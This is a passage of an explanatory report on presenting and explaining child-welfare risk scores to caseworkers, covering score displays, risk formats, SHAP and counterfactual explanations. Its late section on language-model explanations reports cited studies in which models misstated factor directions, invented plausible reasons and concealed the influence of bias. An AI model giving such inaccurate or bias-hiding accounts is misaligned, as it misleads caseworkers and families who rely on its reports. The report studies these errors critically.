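As in Allegheny, the score for a referral is the highest of any child's, so the screen should say whose it is.

### What caseworkers did with the scores

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) take the closest look at how caseworkers read these scores, using transcripts of real screening meetings in Douglas County. Soon after the county introduced the tool in 2019, it began randomly choosing which teams would see the score, and agreed to film some meetings. The researchers had usable recordings of 41 meetings, which covered 207 referrals. Teams spent about 12 minutes on a referral, including less than three minutes of initial discussion about what to do. Teams with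 access to the score were supposed to look at it after that discussion and then make their final decision.

The screen showed the score on a dial, next to a chart of the predicted percentage of children entering out-of-home care at each of the 20 scores. In the transcripts, caseworkers discussed the score but never the percentages.

All of them had attended a three-hour training session. According to Vaithianathan and colleagues, the session covered how the developers had built the model and how well it predicted, but much of the time went to the county's rules for using it. Usually one person in the room could explain what the scores meant. Others said they did not know or had not read the training materials. One took a high score to mean that "there's a lot of risk factors".

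Scores in the middle of the scale frustrated caseworkers most. One team that could not decide about a complicated referral looked up the score and found an 8, which didn't help. "It's like, eh?" one caseworker said. The team seems to have read 8 as middling on a scale of 20, but the chart on the same screen showed a risk of under 5 in 100. That makes removal fairly clearly unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the allegation was true. Another caseworker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me. I don't know what that means." A score of 12 meant that the child's predicted risk was higher than that of at least 55 percent of the child-referrals from the Denver area.

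Eiermann and colleagues suggest two reasons why nobody used the percentages. The dial may have drawn all the attention, or the percentages may have differed too little in the middle of the scale to seem worth discussing. A better screen could solve the first problem but not the second, because no display can add information that the model does not have. In the second case, workers would have been right to find little in a middle score.

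When the score matched the team's decision, nobody questioned it. When it didn't, the team usually looked for a fault in the score. Caseworkers sometimes made a game of guessing the score, and they expected a long family history to produce a high one. Their explanations for scores that surprised them were of three kinds:

- **The tool relied too much on the past.** One team closed a referral with a score of 19 because the earlier concerns were "from the past" and the agency had already looked into them.
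- **It gave too much weight to particular factors.** Caseworkers suspected that parents' drinking pushed scores up even when the parents had recently stopped.
- **It lacked context.** One team closed another referral with a score of 19, about possible neglect, because the child had food and soap and had made it home from school.

Some of these explanations were sound. The trainers had told staff that the score did not reflect the current allegation, so a team that set aside a low score because a child had just been injured was using the tool as intended. Others were mistaken. One caseworker thought a score was low because the family's only history was a drink-driving charge, but the tool did not use parents' criminal records. A short list of the records behind the score would have corrected that mistake, but a percentage would not have.

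The researchers found two cases in which a high score led a team to do more than it had planned. In one, the team had decided to close an ambiguous report of physical abuse, but reconsidered after seeing a score of 16. In the other, the team had seen no need for a new referral because the child already had an open one. After seeing a score of 20, they alerted the colleagues handling the open referral and proposed a joint investigation of the new allegation of sexual abuse.

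Across the referrals, the score had no significant association with the decision to investigate (β = −0.02, *p* = 0.72). Each extra point on the scale went with about 2 percent lower odds of an investigation, a difference that could be due to chance. But the estimate is imprecise. With a standard error of 0.04, the odds at a score of 20 could be from about a sixth to about three times the odds at a score of 1. The transcripts are better evidence that scores rarely changed minds. A team that never saw a score could still make decisions that matched it by reading the same family history.

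The study covered one county in the first months of a new tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. The county has since updated the tool and changed how its teams meet. The caseworkers might also have paid more attention to the score if they had seen it before their discussion, because a team that has just agreed on a decision has a reason to defend it. Before the launch, the county spent four weeks trying both orders, with the score shown before the discussion and then after it. Staff worried that a team that saw a high score first would choose an investigation without further thought. Randomised trials are a better test of how much scores change decisions overall.

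### Restating the risk as a count

Since nobody discussed the percentages on the chart, an agency could put the risk into a sentence:

> Of every 100 children with a score of 20, we expect about 35 to enter out-of-home care within two years and about 65 not to.

For a score of 8, the two numbers in the same sentence would be fewer than 5 children and more than 95. Those numbers would have given the team that shrugged at its 8 something more definite to discuss.

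The evidence is mixed on whether counts such as "10 in 100" are easier to understand than percentages. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, reviewed experiments on how patients and other lay readers understand health risks. They found conflicting results on whether people find or remember "10 in 100" more easily than "10%". Guides to explaining risk still often recommend counts, and *Beyond Fracture Probability* (2026), an article about communicating the risk of broken bones, describes them as consistently easier to understand than percentages.

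A more convincing argument for counts is that they make the writer say who is being counted. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (2013), a primer for people who write decision aids for patients, criticizes "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because it leaves out the group. The primer accepts both "10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes" and "10% of those with pre-diabetes", as long as the sentence also gives the time period. An agency that prefers percentages can therefore keep them if it states both the group and the period.

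Counts may also make a risk feel larger. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence risk assessment and risk communication*, found that a psychiatric patient's risk of violence was perceived as much higher when it was described as "2 out of 10" than as "20%". They thought that counts brought more frightening images to mind. According to *Communicating Violence Risk*, clinicians were more likely to keep a patient in hospital when they read "20 out of 100 patients" than when they read "20% likely".

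Yet the second part of the review, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (2025), rates the evidence as strong that the two formats do not differ in how large a risk seems. The disagreement may arise partly because the review covered lay readers, while Slovic and colleagues were interested in clinicians. But that can't be the whole explanation, because a study published after the review's search ended in 2020 also found a difference. In *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* (2026), people who read about a flu vaccine expected a higher risk of fever from counts than from percentages.

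Caseworkers, like clinicians, judge danger professionally, so the findings about clinicians are probably more relevant. An agency that switches from "35 percent" to "35 of every 100 children" might see more investigations even if the risk stayed the same. That increase would not show which format gives the more accurate impression. Giving both is a reasonable compromise, and *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (2021) describes researchers who did much the same, using percentages throughout and translating one into a count to balance readers' impressions.

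The evidence against the "1 in X" format, as in "1 in 3" and "1 in 20", is firmer. Ancker and colleagues counted 16 findings in which this format made a risk seem larger or more worrying than other formats, and six in which it made no difference. The denominator also changes each time, so a reader has to remember that 1 in 20 is a smaller risk than 1 in 3. Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker (2025), in *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities*, found strong support for keeping the same denominator, because it helps people calculate correctly.

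Counts can also help a reader who has to combine several rates, for example to work out how many flagged families are false positives. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (2025), 329 medical and psychology students calculated how likely a positive test result was to be correct. 36 percent got it right with counts, compared with 22 percent with odds and likelihood ratios, a more technical format. Nearly two-thirds got it wrong even with counts, so an agency should do this calculation for its staff and show the answer.

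### Choosing a display

An agency can show the same prediction in several ways:

| Display | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Number from 1 to 20 | It is compact and lets staff rank cases | Readers may take the middle of the scale for a middling risk |
| Percentage or count | It gives the size of the risk | It needs a group and a period, and staff may ignore it beside a larger number |
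| Band, such as "low" or "high" | It is quick to read and easy to link to a rule | It hides differences within the band, and people disagree about what the words mean |
| Colour or gauge | It catches the eye | It can change how people act without telling them the risk |
| Text only | There is no number to misread | The reader cannot tell how large the risk is |

Words alone are the riskiest way to present a probability. In *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* (2020), people who read that a side effect was "very common" put its probability at about 75 percent on average. Those who read "very common, 40 out of 100" put it at about 54 percent. Adding the number removed more than half of the error, but people still overestimated the probability they had just been given. Nobody appears to have run the same test on Allegheny's "high-risk protocol" label, which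 corresponds to about 48 in 100. If screeners respond as those readers did, many will think removal is much more likely than it is.

*Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk* (2024) recommends giving each term with its numerical range. This would also show where a band is too wide. In Douglas County, "low" would be a fair label for scores of 1 to 8, all of which meant a risk of less than 5 in 100. A "medium" band from 9 to 19 would group children whose risk was around 5 in 100 with others whose risk was several times higher. *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health* (2026) makes the same objection to bands for violence risk, but accepts that they are practical.

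Gauges like Douglas County's dial can affect behaviour. In *Message Delivery Strategy Influences Willingness to Comply With Biosecurity* (2021), an experiment on measures to prevent infection, people complied 58 percent of the time when the message gave the risk as a number, 67 percent when it put the number on a gauge, and 72 percent when it used a gauge labelled in words. Compliance depended far more on the size of the risk, rising from 26 percent at a 1 percent risk of infection to 94 percent at 25 percent. More compliance may be welcome on a farm, but a screening team needs to choose the right families to investigate, and a display that prompts more investigations at every score does not help it do that.

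Colour probably works much like a label, though there is little direct evidence. In one experiment that Ancker and colleagues reviewed, adding labels such as "normal" or "positive" to a test result strengthened people's reactions to it in both directions. Showing an 18 on a red background might also strengthen people's reactions to it.

A text-only display avoids the problems of showing numbers, and Pennsylvania chose one for a sentencing tool. It works well for an agency that wants staff to take a particular step, such as looking for more information, but much less well for a team that has to weigh the risk against other evidence.

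Another option is an icon array, a picture of 100 small figures with 35 of them coloured. Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that the full array makes a risk seem smaller than a number does, and that showing only the 35 coloured figures makes it seem larger. Adding the full array to a count doesn't change people's impressions of the risk or how much they worry about it, so it would be of little use on a screen that staff read every morning. It could be more useful in training, where people have time to look at the 65 uncoloured figures. Readers remember an array of human figures better than an array of blocks.

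Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues conclude that no single format is best for every purpose. Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability* suggests that experts who testify about violence risk combine several formats so that jurors do not overestimate the danger. For a screening team, the evidence favours a sentence with the count and the percentage in the largest type, the score in small type for reference, and no dial. The agency should still test this layout on its own staff, because most of these experiments involved people who read about a risk only once. A caseworker may see several scores in a morning and soon stop reading the sentences around them.

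### The rate for a group and the future of one child

The figure "35 of every 100 children" involves two kinds of uncertainty, which an explanation can easily confuse. The rate may be slightly wrong because it comes from a limited number of cases. Also, nobody can tell from even an accurate rate what will happen to a particular child.

Statisticians usually express uncertainty about the rate as a range. If *p* is the rate and *n* the number of children behind it, an approximate 95 percent range is:

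*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The developers tested the Douglas County model on 66,716 child-referrals. The top 5 percent is about 3,300. If the 35 percent came from those 3,300, the range would be about 33 to 37 percent. It should be a little wider, because siblings and repeated referrals are not independent cases. With only 40 children, the range would be about 20 to 50 percent.

Ranges for small groups can be too wide to support any conclusion. The ratio of 1.4 that Vaithianathan and colleagues found for fatal and near-fatal incidents among Black children had a 95 percent range of 0.5 to 3.9, so the risk could have been anywhere from half as high to nearly four times as high. A trainer who quoted only the 1.4 would wrongly suggest that the county knew how well the score worked for these children.

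A narrow range makes a group average sound like precise knowledge of one child. In "This child has a 35 percent chance of removal, plus or minus 2," the 2 points describe only how well the county knows the average for the group. Her own predicted probability could be well above or below 35 percent, since a score of 20 covers every probability above the cut-off. Her outcome will also depend on facts missing from the records.

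The evidence on wording is thin. Ancker and colleagues found that people may have slightly more trouble answering questions about "8 to 12%" than about "10%". Studies disagree about whether a range makes a risk seem larger. Adding a sentence such as "We cannot predict the future of any one person" does not appear to change how likely people think the event is, so it probably would not lead an agency's staff to discount the rate. But those studies did not show that the sentence serves its purpose of making people less certain about the individual.

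Until someone tests this with caseworkers, it seems sensible to put "about" before the number on the screen and leave the range for the training manual, where there is room to explain what it measures. The text for a referral might read:

> The highest score on this referral is 20, for the youngest child. Of every 100 children with this score, we expect about 35 (35 percent) to enter out-of-home care within two years and about 65 not to. We do not know which group this child will be in.

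If the probability shown with a score is based on few children, the agency should also say so on the screen: "This figure comes from only 40 children, so the true rate could be much higher or lower."

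## Explaining the prediction in a single case

A screener may know that about 35 of every 100 children with a score of 20 enter out-of-home care and still not know why this child scored 20. Researchers have tried three kinds of explanation with caseworkers and judges. Factor contributions show how much each factor moved the prediction away from the average prediction. Counterfactual explanations describe what would have to be different for the result to change. Similar past cases show what happened to other families with comparable records. An invented model with only two factors is enough to show how each method works.

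### Factor contributions

Suppose a county's model is:

log-odds = −3.0 + 0.30 × past referrals + 0.80 (if the child is under one)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Analysts add up weights on this scale because a sum can be any number, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. This formula turns the sum back into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

Suppose also that referred children have two past referrals on average and that one in ten is an infant. The average case then has log-odds of −3.0 + 0.60 + 0.08 = −2.32, which is a probability of about 9 percent. An infant with five past referrals has log-odds of −3.0 + 1.50 + 0.80 = −0.70, or about 33 percent. The contribution of each factor is:

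contribution = weight × (this child's value − average value)

| | Average case | This child | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past referrals | 2 | 5 | 0.30 × (5 − 2) = +0.90 |
| Under one | 0.1 | 1 | 0.80 × (1 − 0.1) = +0.72 |
| Log-odds | −2.32 | −0.70 | +1.62 |
| Probability | 9% | 33% | |

The two contributions add up to the whole difference between this child and the average case, so the explanation leaves nothing out.

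Comparing a child with the average can cause confusion, though. A child with one past referral gets a contribution of 0.30 × (1 − 2) = −0.30, so the screen would list a past referral among the reasons for a *lower* score. MIT News' *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers* describes the same problem with a real tool, where three past referrals can lower a child's score if the average in the data is higher. A screener who sees this may decide that the model is broken. Wording the reason as "Fewer past referrals than the average referred child (1, compared with 2)" would probably prevent the misunderstanding.

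### How SHAP generalises the calculation

Multiplying weights by differences works here because each past referral adds 0.30 to the sum, whatever the child's age. In many models, the effect of one factor depends on another, so a factor's contribution depends on the order in which analysts introduce them.

The same thing happens in the invented model if a county wants contributions in percentage points. Entering the five referrals first raises the average case's prediction from 9 to 19 percent. Entering the child's age first raises it from 9 to 17 percent, and the referrals then raise it to 33 percent. The referrals therefore contribute 10.5 points in the first order and 16.4 in the second.

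SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, is the most widely used solution. It averages a factor's effect over every possible order, an idea from game theory, where it is a way to divide a payoff among players. In slightly simplified notation, the formula given by Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

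φᵢ is the contribution of factor *i*, and *n* is the number of factors. The sum covers every group *S* of the other factors, including the empty group, and |*S*| is the number of factors in the group. *f*(*S*) is the prediction when only the factors in *S* have this child's values. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the factors in which exactly the factors in *S* come before factor *i*.

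Two factors can be added in two orders, and SHAP averages each factor's contribution over both. The referrals contribute (10.5 + 16.4)/2, or about 13 points, and the child's age contributes (7.9 + 13.7)/2, or about 11, which add up to the 24-point difference between 9 and 33 percent. Factors outside *S* are set to their average values here. SHAP software usually averages the predictions over many past cases instead, which would change the points slightly. On the log-odds scale the order makes no difference, so SHAP gives the same +0.90 and +0.72 as the simple multiplication.

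A model with 126 factors, like Allegheny's, has more than 10³⁷ such groups, too many to try one by one. Software therefore uses shortcuts. For a weighted sum, the shortcut is the multiplication shown in the table.

### Contributions on the screen in Colorado

Zytek and colleagues used SHAP in Sibyl, the tool they designed with the 19 Colorado screeners and supervisors. The researchers had noticed that screening teams spent much of each discussion listing what made a family more or less worrying and weighing one list against the other. Showing how each factor contributed to the score could fit into that routine. Sibyl displayed a bar for each factor, red and pointing right if the factor raised the score, or blue and pointing left if it lowered it.

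Sibyl also had a screen of similar past cases and a "sandbox" where screeners could change a factor and see the new score. Two other screens described the model in general. One ranked the factors by importance. The other showed, for past cases with a given score, the typical factor values and how many of the children were later removed.

Thirteen screeners took part in the formal test, which left out the similar cases because screeners had objected to them. They read real descriptions of past referrals with the names changed, looked at simulated records and scores, and made a decision on each case. In 67 of the 73 case analyses, or 91.8 percent, they reported that the contributions had helped. The figure was 20.5 percent for the screen of typical values and 16.4 percent for the sandbox, and nobody ever chose the ranking of factors. (MIT News gives the result as more than 90 percent of screeners,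 but the percentage refers to case analyses.)

This is good evidence of what screeners like to see when they have a few minutes to decide, but not that it improves their decisions. The simulated families had no real outcomes, so nobody could check whether the screeners had chosen well. Screeners most often said they trusted the model because its score agreed with their own intuition.

The researchers had first tried Sibyl on 12 data and social scientists, who were as keen on the contributions as the screeners were. But these participants reported relying heavily on the model in 46.4 percent of cases, compared with 15.6 percent for the screeners. One wrote that they had no idea what was going on in a case, so they deferred to the model completely. An agency that tests its screens on office staff or students could therefore misjudge how caseworkers will use them.

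### Wording and overlapping factors

The first version of Sibyl listed more than 400 factors, many with weights at or near zero, so the researchers cut the default list to the ten with the largest contributions.

Some of the model's factors overlapped. It had one factor for a child's age in years and others for age bands, such as "less than 1 year old". A band could show a large contribution while the age in years showed almost none, which looked contradictory. In the sandbox, a screener could set a child's age to ten and leave the box for infants ticked. Zytek and colleagues merged such factors into one line and summed their contributions, which is valid because contributions are additive. The same fix would suit Allegheny's overlapping counts of recent reports, where one line could show how much a family's whole history of reports had added to the score.

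Statements marked true or false were another obstacle, so the final version made only true statements about the child. For example, "Child has siblings: False" became "Child does not have siblings".

Rewording would not resolve one other complaint. A screener saw that two parents' missing dates of birth had lowered a score considerably, "which I can't imagine is protective". The bar may have described the model accurately. Perhaps the agency tends to lack birth dates for parents it has had little contact with, and those families have fewer removals. But a missing birth date is not a sensible reason to worry less about a child, and analysts should consider whether the model needs the factor at all.

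Sibyl's labels may have made this worse. The researchers avoided "positive" and "negative" contributions because a positive contribution is bad for the family, and used the screeners' own terms, "risk factors" and "protective factors". But in social work, a protective factor is something that helps keep a child safe, such as a reliable grandmother. "Raised the score" and "lowered the score" are less familiar headings, but they don't imply that a missing birth date protects a child.

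The order of the list may also matter. Zytek and colleagues warn that people give too much weight to what they have read most recently or remember best, so starting with the reasons for a low score could lead to different decisions than starting with the reasons for a high one. Sibyl's final version can show the two sets of reasons side by side.

### What Allegheny's workers wanted from an explanation

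In *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) showed 12 Allegheny call screeners and supervisors ten ideas for improving their tool. One sketch listed the factors that had most influenced a score beside things the tool could not take into account. Six of the eight workers who saw it thought it would help. One supervisor said that if the listed factors had little to do with the case, she would have better grounds for overriding the score. Like the Colorado screeners, the workers wanted to know which factors the model had used and how much each had counted.

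The screeners also wanted to see the reports behind the factors. One screener who was shown the line "mother's fourth referral" asked, "What is in the report?" The four referrals might all be about the same incident, or come from neighbours who were tired of children playing outside. In the invented model, four reports about one incident contribute as much as reports of four separate incidents. A list of contributions would not show the difference, but a link from the factor to the original reports would.

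The most popular idea was a screen that let workers add or remove factors and people and see a new score. All eight who saw it expected it to help. One supervisor wanted to discount a father's jail time from ten years earlier because the father had since turned his life around. Workers also proposed safeguards, such as showing the supervisor both the original and adjusted scores and requiring a written reason.

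A county that built such a screen would have to decide what "removing" a factor means. In the invented model, replacing the infant's five referrals with zero lowers her prediction from 33 to 10 percent, while replacing them with the average of two lowers it to 17 percent. A screener who ticked "ignore past referrals" would probably not realise that the software was substituting a preset number.

Workers were also interested in a warning that a case was unusual or that records were missing. One remembered a child with serious behavioural problems whose case the office had to investigate despite a low score. The child had been treated in another county, so the tool had no record of the treatment. A list of contributions cannot reveal such a gap, because it covers only the information the model has. Workers were less sure about a curve showing the range of possible scores, and one expected it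 would "just make me even more confused".

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation needs no bars or log-odds. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, define it as the solution to:

find the *x′* that minimises *d*(*x*, *x′*), subject to *f*(*x′*) = *y′*

Here *x* is the real case, *x′* an imaginary one, *f* the model, *y′* the different result someone is interested in, and *d* a measure of how far apart two cases are. The explanation is the smallest change to the case that would have changed the result.

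Suppose the county flags every child whose prediction is 20 percent or more. It flags the infant with five past referrals because her prediction is 33 percent. With three referrals her prediction would be 21 percent, still high enough to be flagged, but with two it would be 17 percent. The explanation would therefore be, "If this child had had two past referrals instead of five, the county would not have flagged her."

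A child over one with five referrals has a prediction of 18 percent, so "if this child had been over one, the model would not have flagged her" is also true. Analysts have to define *d* so that a difference of three referrals is either larger or smaller than the difference between an infant and an older child, and that choice determines which of the two explanations describes the smallest change. Two counties with the same model could therefore give different explanations for the same child.

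### Why neither explanation is about causes

Both "+0.90 for past referrals" and "17 percent with two referrals" correctly describe how the model's output would change with a different input. They do not show that past referrals put a child in danger, or that fewer would have kept her safe. If a clerk deleted three of the five referrals, the prediction would fall to 17 percent even though nothing in the home had changed.

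The weight of 0.30 came from comparing different families. Families with five past referrals may also have had more illness, worse housing or more hostile neighbours than those with two, and the county may have recorded harm in such families more often. If the model has no other factor for these differences, the weight on referrals includes their effects. The 17 percent is therefore an estimate for other infants who actually had two referrals, not of what this infant's risk would be if some event in her past had gone differently.

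This matters most for factors that people can change. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), a pilot study with ten doctors, gives this example of a counterfactual explanation: "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%". A doctor would read that as the effect of a treatment. But a model fitted to past records can only show that patients with lower cholesterol had lower risk, and some of them probably also exercised more or smoked less. An accurate version would be: "For a patient with cholesterol 40 mg/dL lower and otherwise identical records, the model's estimate would be 15 percent lower."

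Colorado's screeners had asked for this kind of information in their first interviews. They wanted to know what could change about a child to reduce the risk, which their model did not show. When they later saw the sandbox, they worried that colleagues would take it as advice about what to do for a family. Zytek and colleagues also found that explanations based on changed inputs made participants more likely to think they were learning about causes.

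For the infant in the example, the text on the screen might be:

> The estimate is higher than average because this child has had 5 past referrals (the average is 2) and is under one year old. These facts explain the estimate, but they do not show what is causing problems in this family or what would help.

### Eight judges and a list of hypothetical changes

Yacoby and colleagues tested counterfactual explanations on eight sitting judges in two American states. All worked in districts that use the Public Safety Assessment, a tool for deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. It uses nine factors, including age, pending charges and past convictions, to score the risk of a new arrest and the risk of missing a court date, each from 1 to 6. A local table converts the scores into a recommendation, which in the study ranged from A (release without conditions) to F (no release).

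The judges read about realistic but invented defendants and thought aloud on a video call. After deciding on each defendant, they saw a list of single changes to the record that would have made the recommendation stricter or more lenient, such as one missed court date instead of two. They could then revise their decision. The researchers hoped the list would show the judges how sensitive the tool was to such changes. A judge who saw that one old conviction had moved a defendant up by several levels might look into that conviction, or rely less on the recommendation.

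At first the judges mistook the hypothetical changes for facts about the defendant. One read the entry about missed court dates and said, "he's only got one failure to appear". Another, shown a list of changes in each direction, asked, "Is he the less one or is he the more one?" Several wanted details of a pending charge that did not exist. The tool treats every pending charge alike, but it matters a great deal to a judge whether the charge is for shoplifting or assault.

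Once the researchers had explained that the changes were imaginary, the judges stopped paying attention to them. One asked, "If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?" The judges had to decide about the defendant in front of them, and nothing about him had changed.

The first four judges had received a short tutorial and some comprehension questions. For the other four, the researchers added a live presentation with examples of how to use the list, and asked the judges to explain counterfactuals back to them. Nearly all did this well, but a few minutes later they made the same mistake with the actual cases.

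Yacoby and colleagues think the judges' legal training was the obstacle. Lawyers often ask whether an injury would have happened if the defendant had behaved differently. That question is about a person's actions, while the list described how a formula behaves. Eight judges are a small sample, but none used the list as intended while deciding a case. The researchers point out that a judge who made the first misreading and detained someone because of a hypothetical conviction would probably violate that person's right to due process.

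One judge, though, saw a use for the list and would start to question the tool's arithmetic if a single change moved the recommendation several levels. The judge might also use the list in a live hearing to decide what to ask the lawyers, for example whether a defendant with old missed court dates had since been through treatment. Colorado's screeners similarly thought the sandbox could help supervisors review past decisions. For both groups, counterfactuals seem more useful for checking a model than for deciding a case.

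### Similar past cases

Software finds similar cases by measuring the distance between the new case and each old one, then showing the nearest few. A common measure is:

distance = √[(*w*₁ × difference in factor 1)² + (*w*₂ × difference in factor 2)² + …]

Each *w* sets how much a factor counts towards similarity. The first version for Sibyl counted all factors equally. In the two-factor example, setting every *w* to 1 makes a ten-year-old with five past referrals (distance 1) more similar to the infant with five than another infant with three is (distance 2). Most screeners would disagree. With the model's own weights of 0.30 and 0.80, the distances are 0.80 for the ten-year-old and 0.60 for the other infant, so the other infant is more similar.

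Kawakami and colleagues rewrote the factors to make them understandable, computed nearest neighbours from real Allegheny records, and showed workers the three closest cases with their outcomes. Six of nine thought this would be at least somewhat useful. Some hoped it would make decisions more consistent, and one screener said past outcomes would help her back up a recommendation. Some who saw a use for it also had doubts. One screener did not believe that the measures on the screen were the ones that determine whether a child goes into care. Another warned that colleagues might assume similar cases always end the same way, which would make old biases harder to correct.

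One supervisor rejected the idea of comparing a case with similar ones, asking, "Why do I care what's similar? It's not this case." She argued that what happened at a neighbour's house has nothing to do with what is going on at yours. Her objection applies equally to the score, which also summarises what happened to other families. If many workers share her objection, the agency has a disagreement about prediction itself, and a clearer display will not resolve it.

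Three cases are also too few to show how high a risk is. If each of three similar children had a 33 percent chance of removal, the chance that none of them was removed would be about 30 percent. A screener who saw three children safely at home would probably feel reassured about a case whose predicted risk is well above average. A count over hundreds of past cases is much more reliable, though less vivid.

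Screeners in Colorado told Zytek and colleagues that they are meant to avoid basing decisions on past cases that seem similar, because this can lead to bias and self-fulfilling prophecies. County officials still thought the screen showing such cases could help them review odd predictions afterwards, so the researchers redesigned it for that purpose, with a detailed timeline of each child's history.

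### Explanations written by language models

Some readers find bar charts and tables of SHAP values hard to read, so developers have begun to give the values to a language model and ask for a paragraph. The predictive model still makes the prediction, and the language model only describes how it did so. This is safer than letting a language model make a judgement and then explain it, because an agency can at least check the paragraph against the SHAP values. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) found cases in which language models' explanations of their own answers hid the influence of social bias.

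Readers tend to like written explanations. In *CHiRPE* (2026), five clinicians rated how well different formats matched the way they think about symptoms, giving a written narrative 5.8 and a plot of individual words 2.0 on a scale of 1 to 7. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people explanatory charts with and without text from a language model. With the text, people rated their understanding of the model 0.35 points higher and their trust in it 0.26 points higher on five-point scales. The gain was largest among those who had seen the fewest such charts before. But the experiment did not test whether people understood the charts correctly, so some people may have become more confident in a mistake.

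Evidence on the accuracy of written explanations varies. *Explainable AI for Mental Health Emergency Returns* (2025) predicted which patients would come back to an emergency department. Experts who checked its explanatory paragraphs found one error, a 92 that should have been 93. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) found errors in about 30 of 100 paragraphs, but that batch was deliberately chosen as the worst of four.

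The most detailed comparison comes from Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*. They had five language models explain 400 unfavourable decisions about loans, promotions, remedial classes and law school places. Each explanation had to cover the three factors with the largest contributions. The table shows how often the language models got three things right, as percentages:

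| Language model | The factor's value | Whether it helped or hurt | Its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 |

Even 98.6 percent is less comfortable than it looks. With three factors in each explanation, about 4 percent of explanations would reverse at least one of them if the errors were independent. In an office that makes 15,000 screening decisions a year, that is about 600. (Errors probably cluster in the same explanations, which would lower the number.)

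The errors were also hard to spot. In 86 percent of the reversals, the language model presented a point in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these "plausible falsehoods", because they sound right but contradict the SHAP values. Some students had no failed classes, and their three main factors all pointed towards passing. Two of the language models still gave reasons for the unfavourable prediction, and told some of these students that they had "faced challenges in the past". The same error could easily occur with child protection records, where a language model asked to explain why one past referral lowered a score may well write that the referral raised it.

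The explanations were wrong more often for some groups than for others. In the data on promotions, one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had that much experience, so the explanation got the direction of the most important factor right for only 37 percent of women, compared with 70 percent of men. There was a similar gap between younger and older staff. Relabelling employees' ages barely changed it, which indicates that other details in their files caused the errors.

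Telling the language model about race or health caused different problems. In 38 percent of its explanations for non-white law school applicants and 12 percent of those for white applicants, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated that race and gender had played no part in the decision. Explanations were limited to 250 words, so these statements left less room to explain the decision. GPT-4o mini told some students that their poor health could affect their results, although its instructions stated that the predictive model had not used health. Leaving such details out of the instructions mostly solved these problems but did not reduce the reversals. Fixing those required a more accurate language model.

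Automatic checking reduces errors. In He and Martens's system, one language model writes the paragraph and another extracts each factor's value, direction and rank from it. A simple program compares these with the SHAP table, and the first language model rewrites the paragraph to correct any mismatch. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, the number of paragraphs with errors fell from 30 to 6 after one rewrite and to 3 after two. When the researchers added another language model to make the prose flow better, more factors ended up in the wrong order.

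A screening office may not need a language model to explain a score. If the screen shows ten factors, staff can write a sentence for each in advance, and ordinary software can fill in the numbers, such as "Past referrals: 5 (average 2). This raised the score." The text would be dull, but nobody would have to check it for invented reasons.

Early evidence on whether well-written paragraphs improve decisions is discouraging. Lukassen and colleagues produced new explanations of forecasts of a household's electricity use, using a method whose explanations had scored highly for quality in an earlier study. They tested the new explanations on five tasks and found that they did not improve readers' accuracy on any of them. When judging how far off a forecast was, readers were right 41.7 percent of the time with the SHAP values and the model's accuracy figures, and 39.2 percent when they also had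 the written explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. When forecasts were based on abnormal data, the explanations seemed to make readers less likely to notice that something was wrong.

That study used language models in place of human readers, so its results may not apply to caseworkers. But the results suggest that a method can be rated highly for clarity and still produce text that does not help readers.

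### Explanations as a conversation

A worker could ask a chatbot questions instead of reading a fixed paragraph. When Kawakami and colleagues asked four Allegheny workers what they would want to know from such a tool, the workers said they would ask which factors had contributed most to a score, what made a case unusual, which databases the score drew on, and how a family's score had changed from one referral to the next.

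*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment with 306 people, most of them with no background in machine learning. Each participant decided whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with a prediction from a model that was right 70 percent of the time. One group saw only the prediction. Another could also look through a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP values and counterfactuals. Two groups got the same explanations from a chatbot with preset questions, and in one of these groups the chatbot also brought up the factors each participant had relied on at first. The last group could type any question to a chatbot based on GPT-4.

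None of the explanations made people significantly more accurate. Average accuracy was between 62 and 67 percent in every group, lower than the model's alone. But people who saw an explanation were more likely to give up a correct answer when the model was wrong. Those with no explanation kept their correct answer 57 percent of the time on average, compared with 29 percent for those with the dashboard, 23 and 26 percent for those with the preset chatbots, and 11 percent for those with the GPT-4 chatbot. The GPT-4 group also took the longest, at 62 minutes, compared with 22 for those who saw only the prediction.

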